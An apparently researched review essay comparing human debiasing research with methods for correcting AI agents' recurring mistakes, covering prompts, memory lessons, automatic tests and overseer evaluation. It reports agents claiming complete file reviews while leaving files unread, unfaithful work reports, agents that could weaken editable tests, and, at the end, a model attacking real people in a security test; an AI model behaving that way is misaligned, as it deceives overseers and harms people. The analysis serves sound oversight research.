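The advantage of games over videos may not last as long. In one of the experiments, two games beat a video immediately after training, but neither did after twelve weeks. In another study, a game or a slideshow lecture alone lost much of its effect within four weeks, but people who received both kept the benefit.

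Lasting effects don't seem to depend on remembering the lesson. In *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Video Game*, Bessarabova and colleagues found that players' blind spots kept shrinking over eight weeks, even as they forgot some of what the game had taught them about the bias. Perhaps they had picked up a habit that no longer required the explanation. Taking the same kind of test repeatedly could also have helped. In a different study, people who watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than immediately after watching it.

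The evidence that training carries over to new situations is much weaker. Korteling and colleagues call Sellier and colleagues' result marginal, partly because they misread the 19% relative drop in wrong decisions as the share of students who applied the training to the business case. But they are right that one decision in one study is weak evidence that training helps in real life. Of the students who had trained 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained 11 days before. That difference could easily be due to chance, but so could much of the remaining benefit in the group with the longer delay.

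Longer courses may do better than single sessions. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a field experiment in which critical thinking classes reduced several biases. Most of the other evidence on lasting effects comes from single sessions with a few related games, all aimed at the same six or so biases.

Doctors sometimes stop looking once they find one problem, or settle on a diagnosis because they have recently seen a similar case. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught senior medical students to recognize these biases and counter them with rules, such as continuing to search after the first finding. On computer-based cases, the trained students made about as many errors as untrained ones.

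One possible reason is that the students lacked medical knowledge rather than a thinking strategy. Searching an X-ray again doesn't help a student who can't recognize the second fracture. Mamede and colleagues (2020) had doctors study the features that distinguish diseases with similar symptoms, without teaching them about bias. They later exposed the doctors to a case that made one of those diseases come to mind easily. These doctors were less likely to give that diagnosis when it was wrong than doctors who had studied other diseases.

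## Do the methods that worked in people also work in agents?

Some methods that worked in people also work in agents. Models that reason before answering found a hidden rule more often when a prompt made them look for evidence against their current guess. Written guidance also improved a lot when an agent tested it and kept the versions that worked. Plain warnings had small or unpredictable effects. Unlike people, an agent can also ask a copy of itself that has never seen a misleading fact.

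In one mistake from Meiklejohn's account, Claude fixed a date-handling fault in one of two background processes and left it in the other. Each of the methods used with people suggests a different way to write the obvious lesson, "make sure a fix is complete".

### Which biases models have

A method for reducing a human bias can only help a model that shares the bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Every decision came in a neutral version and a version with a feature that biases people, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score is

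$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the model's average answers to the biasing and neutral versions, $n$ is the number of answer options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model erred in the same direction as people.

Only anchoring had a clearly positive score. Framing reliably pushed the models in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of what one has already put into it) also leaned in that direction, though five decisions per bias is weak evidence. If a model already errs in the opposite direction from people, a lesson copied from a psychology textbook could make the error worse.

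Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases. But GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, so the experiment didn't test long deliberation in these two models.

A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising. It lowered anchoring on all five anchoring decisions. With so few decisions, though, a simple sign test can't rule out chance even when all five agree, since

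$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.06$$

Kraishan's own test gave almost the same value, 0.057.

### Warnings

Some warnings do change models' answers. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a hindsight experiment on current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models first estimated how likely an everyday event was. In separate sessions, they learned that the event had happened and estimated what they would have predicted from the situation alone.

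When the prompt also included an instruction to set the outcome aside, these three models' estimates were slightly lower than their real predictions, the reverse of hindsight bias. Without that instruction, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting were 0.9 points higher. So the instruction had an effect, and may have led Sonnet 5.5 to overcorrect, whereas Fischhoff's explanation of the bias had no visible effect on people.

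Anchoring may be harder to remove by instruction. Jhang cites 2026 experiments by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still showed anchoring after being told to ignore the anchor number.

Jhang mainly studied a different human method, in which a person makes several estimates and averages them. Jhang had the model give five estimates with weights. This reduced the effect of a random number on the small model Qwen3-8B by about two-thirds. But in gpt-oss-120b, where the number had hardly any effect before, the effect grew about fivefold. A prompt that reduces a bias in one model can therefore increase it in another.

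A warning can also improve one measure of bias while making another worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and a "blind" version stated neither. The table shows how far the models' answers were from their own blind answers, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no").

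| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, but every one of them moved the answers further from what the same model would have decided without seeing race or gender. One reason is that they changed the answers for everyone. When told to ignore race and gender, both models became more favorable to people in general, a side effect that comparing only group averages would have missed. A shift in log-odds doesn't always change a decision, because a "yes" can become a more confident "yes".

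### Looking for evidence against an answer

Asking a model to criticize its own decision isn't always better than warning it. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on pairs of software dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma had the same logic, but one contained biasing words, such as a remark that an option was popular. The table shows how often a model's choice differed between the two versions.

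| Added instruction | Choices that differed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why your decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Don't let any cognitive bias influence you | 10.3% |
| The same warning, plus "You are an unbiased software engineer" | 8.3% |
| State the relevant best practices first, then use them to decide | 7.2% |
| State the best practices, with the warning | 6.3% |

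The warning alone did not produce a statistically significant improvement, but it did significantly better when the prompt also described the model as unbiased. Stating best practices first worked better still. This may help because, unlike a request to explain a possible bias, it gives the model something relevant to base its decision on.

Hindsight bias was an exception. Models that stated best practices were sometimes more affected by knowing the outcome, perhaps because they chose practices that justified it. The measure also records only whether a choice changed, so a model that made the same bad choice twice would get a perfect score.

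The clearest evidence for a human method comes from Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026). *Failing to Falsify* adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and have to work out the rule behind them. They may propose other triples and learn whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" tends to try 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the real rule, any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow.

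Jhaveri and colleagues used many such rules and gave the models up to 45 turns. They compared the basic instructions with two methods that had helped people. In one, the model picks a property of its last triple and tries a triple with the opposite property. In the other, it looks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and a second rule that covers all the triples that don't fit the first. These are the average success rates, calculated from their results for individual models.

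| | Basic instructions | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because they can run in either mode. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches only the first row. Models that answered directly improved slightly with one method and did worse with the other.

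It is less clear that the methods worked by reducing confirmation bias. One model, QwQ-32B, rose from 50% to 59% with the opposites prompt but tried almost the same proportion of triples that contradicted its guess as without it. Jhaveri and colleagues also didn't test a warning about confirmation bias alone, so their experiment doesn't show that considering the opposite works better than a warning.

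Smaller studies of related prompts found similar results but add little. In *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025), ChatGPT matched home-related words with Sara and work-related words with John. When asked "Could you be wrong?", it admitted that it had followed gender stereotypes. But Hills asked this only after flawed or incomplete answers, so the question might also make the model doubt good ones. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested another method used in people, considering a set of similar choices together. ChatGPT agents that judged a series of gambles all at once copied other people's loss aversion only when the possible gain and loss were equal.

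For the date fault, a plain warning would be "don't assume that a fix is complete". A lesson based on considering the opposite would be "assume that the fault is still somewhere in the project, and search for it". This lesson gives the agent something to do, and the search would probably have found the second process.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

Gick and Holyoak found that people learned more from comparing two stories than from reading one story with its principle stated. In Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, seven models did mathematical tasks after reading eight examples in one of three forms:

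- The question and a correct solution.
- The question, a wrong solution and a correct solution.
- The question, a wrong solution, an explanation of the error and a correct solution.

In 88% of the combinations of model, task and problem set, the models did better with pairs of wrong and right solutions alone than with the same pairs plus explanations. Leaving out the explanations raised scores by an average of 1.9 points for solving new problems and 2.2 points for correcting wrong solutions. The pairs also beat 14 correct solutions of about the same total length in more than 80% of cases, so their benefit didn't come from giving the models more text to read.

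The models could apparently work out the explanations for themselves. Four experts rated the models' explanations on a scale from 0 to 2. The explanations scored 0.98 when the models had seen only pairs and 1.01 when they had seen explained examples.

This result challenges self-written lessons, because an explanation of the error is what reflection is meant to add. But GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test what a model learns from explaining its own mistake. The models are also old now, and mathematical solutions are short and easy to compare.

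Alazraki and colleagues also provided a correct solution alongside every wrong one. An agent that has only failed at a task, as in Reflexion, has no correct solution to compare its attempt with.

After the second process was repaired, Claude had a successful case in which both processes had been changed. A memory system could store it with the earlier repair, which changed only one process and left the other failing. Comparing the two would show what "complete" means in this project without a general rule.

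### If-then lessons

If-then plans depend on a person noticing the situation, but software can detect it for an agent. For example, when the agent edits code that reads dates, the software can add this lesson to the context: "If I change how one process reads a date, I will search for every other process that reads one."

AutoGuide (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early step in this direction. It stores each guideline with a description of the situation it applies to and selects the ones that match the agent's current situation. The lessons in Allard and colleagues' study also pair a trigger with an action, and Tang and colleagues found that many harmful lessons stopped doing harm once they included a condition for when to apply them. But a clear condition could help simply by stopping the agent from using a lesson on the wrong tasks, even if the agent reads the lesson long before needing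 it.

Timing seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues found that agents usually did better when they could request stored experience during a task than when they received it at the start. However, an agent asks for help only when it suspects it needs some, so an automatic trigger would be useful for an agent that wrongly believes it has finished a repair.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory system that links each lesson to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full trajectory. The agent sees all the lessons at the start, along with instructions to follow the links if an action fails, if two lessons conflict, or if a lesson lacks a needed detail or came from a failed attempt.

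In three text-based environments, the researchers compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no links. When WikiTrace followed a link because of a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubt about a lesson, it scored 10.4 points higher than the other agent on the same tasks. When it followed a link without such a problem, it scored 3.7 points higher. This fits the idea that information helps most when it arrives during a difficulty. But WikiTrace chose when to look, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways.

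A better test would compare agents that receive a lesson at the start with agents that receive the same lesson when its condition occurs. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Tests, required steps and hidden information

Software can do for agents what checklists and defaults do for people, and more strictly. After the date fault, a developer could write an automatic test that runs every background process against the real database, and block any change that fails it. The agent wouldn't have to retrieve a lesson or recognize that it applies, and the developer wouldn't have to know why the agent had overlooked the second process.

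Such a test covers only the processes it runs, so if someone adds a third process and doesn't add it to the test, the old mistake can come back unnoticed. An agent that is allowed to edit the tests could also weaken them. Many mistakes, such as misjudging what a customer wants, are hard to turn into a test.

A developer can also change the surroundings by starting a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the information that causes the bias. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for sending a question to such a copy. If the question leaves out race and gender, neither can affect the copy's answer.

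The method is again weakest where it depends on the model. GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 3% of cases when nobody asked it to avoid bias, and in 24% when told to ignore race and gender. A third of the calls it made after that instruction still included gendered pronouns. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer but sometimes overrode it. Software that removed the information and made the call automatically would prevent the missed calls and the leftover pronouns.

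This method works only if someone knows in advance which information is misleading. That information is much harder to identify for a coding agent than for a loan decision, where race is an easy example. The agent might be misled by the result of a successful test of the first process, but it also needs to see that result.

### Practice and training

When an agent practises with feedback, it can use the experience to build a better memory, or its developers can use that experience to change the agent's weights.

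*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach. One agent invents practice tasks, a second attempts them, and a third checks the result in the software itself without seeing the second agent's reasoning or memory. The second agent then updates its memory, which stays fixed during the final test. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 82 computer tasks, the number completed in full rose from 31 to 35, and the average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 72.0% to 79.0%. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, the number completed rose only from 33 to 34 out of 67.

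These gains probably overstate how much practice would help with unknown tasks, because the agent that invented the practice tasks could see the real task.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried the second approach. They collected the triples that Qwen3 models proposed under the opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them. They then trained the same models to produce this reasoning without the prompt. The trained models did about as well on the number game as untrained models that had the prompt.

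The trained models also improved on other tasks, which debiasing training has seldom been shown to achieve in people. They got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, although untrained models given the opposites prompt still did better. In a test on competition mathematics problems, the models were told when an answer was wrong and could retry up to five times. After training, the smaller model solved 60% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition, up from 33%. The larger model's rise from 73% to 80% could easily be due to chance.

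A habit of seeking contrary evidence may not have caused these gains. In the mathematics test, the researchers compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so extra training on any kind of long reasoning might have had a similar effect.

This training also differs from practice with feedback in an important way. The models learned to imitate a method, and the training data included games in which that method had failed. A closer counterpart would be to let an agent fail, write a reflection and try again, and then adjust its weights according to whether the reflection helped. The reward for a reflection $r$ could be

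$$A(r) = P(\text{success} \mid r) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no reflection})$$

The second term matters because a retry often succeeds by luck. Without it, training would also reward empty reflections on tasks the agent would have solved anyway. To teach an agent to finish its repairs, developers could plant the same fault in several places in each practice project and count a retry as successful only if the agent fixes every instance.

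### Keeping the lessons that work

Some of the best results come from testing lessons and revising them. Li and colleagues found that self-written skill files lowered agents' scores on SkillsBench. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a small loss too, using GPT-6 Luna on 83 tasks from the same benchmark. But skills that an agent revised through repeated testing did better than skills written by people.

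In Skill∞, the revising agent reads the records of practice attempts, works out what is wrong with the current skill, and proposes one or two new versions. For each version, it writes down what it expects to change and what result would prove that expectation wrong. It then has the new versions tested on automatically scored tasks. A separate reviewer, which sees none of the revising agent's reasoning, rejects versions that make no real change or that agents never open. The process stops after at most four versions per skill.

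The instructions for doing all this are also a skill, and the agent improved them by the same procedure.

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written without testing | 42.9% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with improved instructions | 60.7% |

About two-thirds of the gain over having no skills came before the agent had improved its own instructions. The main improvement was a stricter standard of evidence. Originally, the agent could select a new version that scored no better than the old one if the change addressed a known fault. Under the new rule, a test run also had to show progress on that fault. The share of tied versions that the agent selected fell from 83% to 54%.

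One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. During practice, the individual parts came out correctly but a combined file failed, because the agent had grouped some parts wrongly and left out part of their position. The revising agent added the correct rules to the skill, and a script that does the export. Agents with the original skill had failed all their test attempts, while agents with the new one passed all five. Much of the lesson had become a script that the agent only needed to run.

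Skill∞ had more help than an agent normally gets. The revising agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, so it didn't have to find the cause of a failure from the trajectory alone. The method also needs automatic scoring, and it used an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill. It didn't help on finance tasks, where agents passed 26.7% with its skills and 28.9% with no skills.

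When testing isn't possible, an agent can at least check where a lesson came from. WikiTrace never tests its lessons, but its links let an agent make this check. Lee and colleagues evaluated it on eight sets of tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both lessons and links. ExpeL and ReasoningBank scored 80.3 and 81.7.

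They also measured how often agents failed tasks that they usually solved without memory:

$$\text{Regression} = P(\text{fails with memory} \mid \text{usually succeeds without it})$$

The agent failed 6.5% of these tasks with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. It failed 9.7% when the researchers ran it again without memory. Many failures that look like harm from a bad lesson may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

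The links may have helped in ways other than letting the agent check its lessons. Even when the agent with links opened no records, it scored higher than the agent with lessons alone. It also reported using fewer lessons, so the instructions about checking may have made it more selective.

For the date fault, a developer could test several wordings of the lesson on projects with planted faults and keep the wording that helps the agent miss the fewest faults. A link to the original incident would also help a later agent see that the problem was a mismatch in date formats that affected two processes.

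### How the methods compare

In the table, "no direct test" means that none of these studies compared the method with the simpler alternative named beside it.

| Human method | Counterpart in agents | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a bias | Instruction to avoid the bias or ignore a fact | Jhang; Sovrano and colleagues; Christian and Mazor | Good evidence that effects vary by model and measure |
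| Considering the opposite | Prompt to look for contrary evidence | Jhaveri and colleagues | Good for reasoning models on one kind of puzzle; no direct test against a warning |
| Comparing examples | Wrong and right solutions side by side | Alazraki and colleagues | Good for older models in mathematics; no direct test against self-written lessons |
| If-then plans | Lesson inserted when its condition occurs | Lee and colleagues | Weak and indirect; no direct test against the same lesson read at the start |
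| Checklists and changed surroundings | Automatic test, blocked action or hidden information | Christian and Mazor | Hidden facts can't affect the answer; no direct test of an enforced check against a written note |
| Practice with feedback | Practice that builds memory or changes weights | Zhu and colleagues; Jhaveri and colleagues | Moderate; no direct test of rewarding useful reflections against ordinary reflection |
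| Keeping methods that pass a trial | Lessons revised and selected by test results | Tao and colleagues | Strong where automatic scoring exists |
| Checking the evidence for a claim | Lessons linked to the attempts behind them | Lee and colleagues | Moderate; tested directly against the same lessons without links |

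## Where does the comparison between people and agents break down?

The comparison is weakest for mistakes that come from a missing fact. If an agent looks for a file in its old location, a note can give it the new one. Other mistakes come from a tendency, such as declaring success too early, which may persist even when the agent has all the relevant facts. Research on human bias is about tendencies, so it gives no reason to expect notes about missing facts to fail. The comparison is limited even for tendencies, because agents often make the same errors as people for different reasons.

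### Missing facts and standing tendencies

One mistake can involve both a missing fact and a failure to check. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. A note about which branch the pull request tracks would probably prevent this mistake next time, but it wouldn't stop the agent from reporting success on another task without checking that its work had reached the right place.

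Notes about facts can change what an agent does. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and learned by writing notes. One had discovered how to shatter rocks, and it built worse towers after researchers erased the technique from its notes. Another had falsely noted that it had to build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them, and it built taller towers after researchers erased that note.

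Such notes can still fail when the facts change. When GPT-5.4-mini had to track changing surroundings in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), most of its failures came from acting against earlier evidence, such as relying on an outdated location, even though it had its full history in context.

Declaring success too early is a good example of a standing tendency. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files in a review fit in each model's context, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The agents' own trajectories showed which files they had read, so the agents had the facts they needed to report the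 gap.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers designed demanding reviews after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably. They suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) similarly suggests that an agent may learn to treat code that runs as a finished task, because broken code produces an error message and a bad business decision usually doesn't.

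*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the two kinds of mistake. Agents attempted tasks either without help or with skill files that a model had distilled from earlier attempts at matched tasks. A language model then labeled the main behavior in each of 528 attempts per condition.

| Main problem | No skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
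| Faulty setup or environment | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Checking the work without running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |

Setup failures almost disappeared, while the habit of checking work without running it hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if notes supply missing facts better than they change tendencies. However, each attempt received only one label. An agent that gets past a setup problem can still fail because it never ran its program, so the skills may have weakened that habit more than the table shows.

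According to the labels, the skills also steadied the agent's procedure in 65.7% of cases, for example by setting out which steps to run and in what order, but gave it knowledge it lacked in only 4.5%. So a written procedure can make an agent more reliable at things it already knows how to do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) similarly found that coding agents followed their instruction files and tested their work more thoroughly, although their results didn't improve significantly.

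A note can only supply a fact that the agent has found. In Jiang and colleagues' study, skills drawn from five successful attempts raised success rates for both agents on all three benchmarks, while skills drawn from five failures lowered success rates in all six cases. A failed attempt may show that one approach is wrong without revealing the right one.

*SkillClaw* (2026), a system that revises skill files, already treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Its instructions call for a brief note if the environment is unreliable, but no more advice if the skill already contained the correct information and the agent didn't use it.

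### What agents can do with a lesson that people can't

An agent can reread a lesson word for word on every run, whereas a person has to remember it at the right moment. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) argues that considering alternatives is one of the most effective ways to reduce bias but is extremely difficult for people to do on their own initiative. Software can give an agent the instruction to consider alternatives every time.

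Agents can also share lessons by copying a file. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a personal repository that three agent tools edited under the same rules. The rules came mainly from sessions with Claude, but Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the unchanged rules in two test scenarios.

Copying also preserves lessons that an agent no longer needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the old failure didn't occur with or without the fix. Three runs per condition are too few to prove that the failures are gone, but a newer model may well keep reading advice about mistakes that only an older model made.

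Developers can turn some lessons into code. In the same experiment, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with one. A written rule about how long tasks take was less successful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the time by at least a factor of two in two of three runs, both with the rule and without it. (This is the opposite of the human planning fallacy.)

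*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that tries to turn learned rules into checks automatically. If no check proves reliable, the system keeps the rule as written guidance. It ignores rules whose meaning is unclear.

Checks that agents build for themselves can miss many failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), 16 programs for the simulated apps in AppWorld each failed under seven changed conditions, and the programs' own checks missed 95% of these failures. In two video games, such checks missed about half.

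### What people have that agents lack

People can turn practice into habit. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes human skills and habits as a kind of memory that people express by acting, without having to recall anything. An agent with fixed weights can't form habits through practice, so it depends on a note just as much after following it many times. The agent that lost its note about shattering rocks, for example, got worse at building towers.

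Agents also depend heavily on an instruction's wording and placement. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed instructions in a tool's description 26% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated the same instructions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the instructions were repeated rather than just moved. The content of the instructions also explained four times as much of the variation as their position did.

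The evidence on position is mixed. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect across models, while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found effects that differed between models. In the second study, nearly all models also followed instructions less reliably once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Wording affects people too. Students judging research on the death penalty ignored a general request to be unbiased but responded to a specific question. So people and agents may differ here only in degree.

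Finally, a person can think back to a mistake and reinterpret it, but an agent has only what the software saved about the event. Saving more doesn't necessarily help. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), 79% of retries at visual puzzles ended in the same dead end, and agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as those without it. All 24 summaries attributed the failures to missing observations or faulty execution, such as a click that hadn't registered. None mentioned that the real cause was the agent using up the free holes.

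### Do agents defend their own work?

Pride and motivated reasoning help sustain the bias blind spot in people. Models are similarly lenient towards their own work, but pride doesn't explain it well.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate their own code and other actions, both in the conversation where they produced them and in a fresh one. In a coding test, models rated a correct program above a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated the program right after writing it, in the same reply. In another setting, leniency toward its own work made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

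Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code typically changed average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. If pride were the cause of the bias, this should have made the model more lenient. The models may not have believed the statement, since the bias was strongest for work they really had produced. But the result fits better with the idea that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written. Extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

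*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related problem: models failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. One added word would hardly overcome pride in a person, so a more likely explanation is that the models had seen few examples in training of a writer stopping to correct an error.

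Models can also change their answers too readily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A proud person would be more likely to resist such advice.

Motivated reasoning may have a closer counterpart in agents. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that training can lead models to reason towards a predetermined outcome. This can happen even if the model has no self-image to protect, as long as training rewarded the outcome.

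### How well models know themselves

An agent that writes "I tend to declare success too early" is making a claim about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such claims contain any special knowledge. They asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in various situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with what the models did. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with its behavior, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

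| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves matched their own behavior no better than their predictions about AI agents in general did. They also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. This resembles people's belief that they are less biased than average, although it could simply come from training models to describe themselves as safe.

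Other evidence is more favorable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results on self-knowledge mixed and cites an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior predicted that behavior better than a second model trained on the same data. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting any model similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

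Records look more useful than introspection for writing lessons. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own past results, the correlation rose to 0.19. A separate model that read the same results reached 0.28.

### Can an agent meet Wilson and Brekke's conditions?

Under Wilson and Brekke's first condition, an agent about to report a finished file review must notice the possible bias. A lesson can provide the warning, and the trajectory shows which files the agent opened. However, the agent would be judging work it has just done, which is when models are most lenient. A fresh copy of the model could compare the file list with the trajectory instead.

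The second condition, wanting to correct the bias, is harder to apply to agents. It is unclear whether a model wants anything, but an instruction to report gaps can take the place of a motive. An agent may leave out gaps because its training rewarded reports for looking complete, and probably not out of pride.

The agent must also know the direction and size of the error, and agents are poor at estimating its size. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that solved 22% to 35% of coding tasks all overestimated their success. In one example, an agent estimated a 72% chance of success before any code existed, and a second agent monitoring the work estimated 78% partway through.

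Developers have an advantage over psychologists here. As Christian and Mazor point out, researchers can't establish whether a single human decision was biased, but they can rerun a model with everything unchanged except the biasing information. Comparing the two runs shows the direction and size of the bias in that one case. For the file review, developers only need to count the unopened files.

Without such a measurement, a correction can go too far. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke on people who had kind thoughts in mind for an arbitrary reason. Once they realized the reason was arbitrary, they often judged another person as less kind than they normally would.

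The last condition is being able to adjust. This should be easy for the agent, which only has to open the remaining files or say that it hasn't. But models sometimes identify the right action and take a different one, so it would be safer for software to block the report until the agent has done one of these two things. An agent can therefore meet all the conditions in the case of this mistake, though mostly with outside help. Meeting them would be much harder for a mistake such as misjudging what a customer wants, because there is no list of files to check.

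### Shared mechanisms and similar outcomes

Some parts of the comparison hold because people and agents face the same kind of problem. No learner can tell what caused a failure just from knowing that it failed, or identify every case a general rule covers just from the rule. Research on how people learn from feedback and from comparing examples is therefore a reasonable guide to what might help agents.

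When people and models describe themselves, both may often rely on general knowledge of how people or AI agents behave. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explained their own judgments much as outsiders would have, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behavior about as well as they would from a general theory of AI agents. The parallel is imperfect because the people were explaining past judgments, while the models were making predictions.

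People and agents have a similar blind spot for their own mistakes, but the causes seem to differ. People protect their view of themselves, while models seem to be affected by where their own work appears in the conversation and by what their training rewarded. There is also no good evidence that embarrassment or wishful thinking causes agents to claim success too early, even though these claims look human.

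It is still unclear whether people and agents fail to use a relevant lesson for the same reason. Students who recalled being late and agents that had a lesson in their context both often behaved as they had before, but the experiments did not test why.

The differences between people and agents affect which human methods are worth borrowing. A method that works by making people less defensive has no obvious use for an agent. Moving a review to a fresh conversation can make a model judge its work more accurately, but people can't separate themselves from their own work in this way.

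## How can an overseer tell whether a lesson has changed behavior?

An overseer can repeatedly return the agent to the situation where it made the mistake, with and without the lesson, and compare how often the mistake recurs. A well-written note, an apology or a few runs without the mistake are much weaker evidence.

### Why a good note is weak evidence

Evidence supports a correction only if it is more likely when the agent has changed than when it hasn't. In odds form,

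$$\frac{P(\text{changed} \mid E)}{P(\text{unchanged} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{changed})}{P(E \mid \text{unchanged})} \times \frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{unchanged})}$$

where $E$ is the evidence. Suppose an agent writes a clear note in 95% of the cases where its behavior later changes and in 90% of those where it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but language models write well in either case. The note then multiplies the odds of a real change by only 1.06.

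Asking the agent to restate the rule has the same weakness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated copies of that test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

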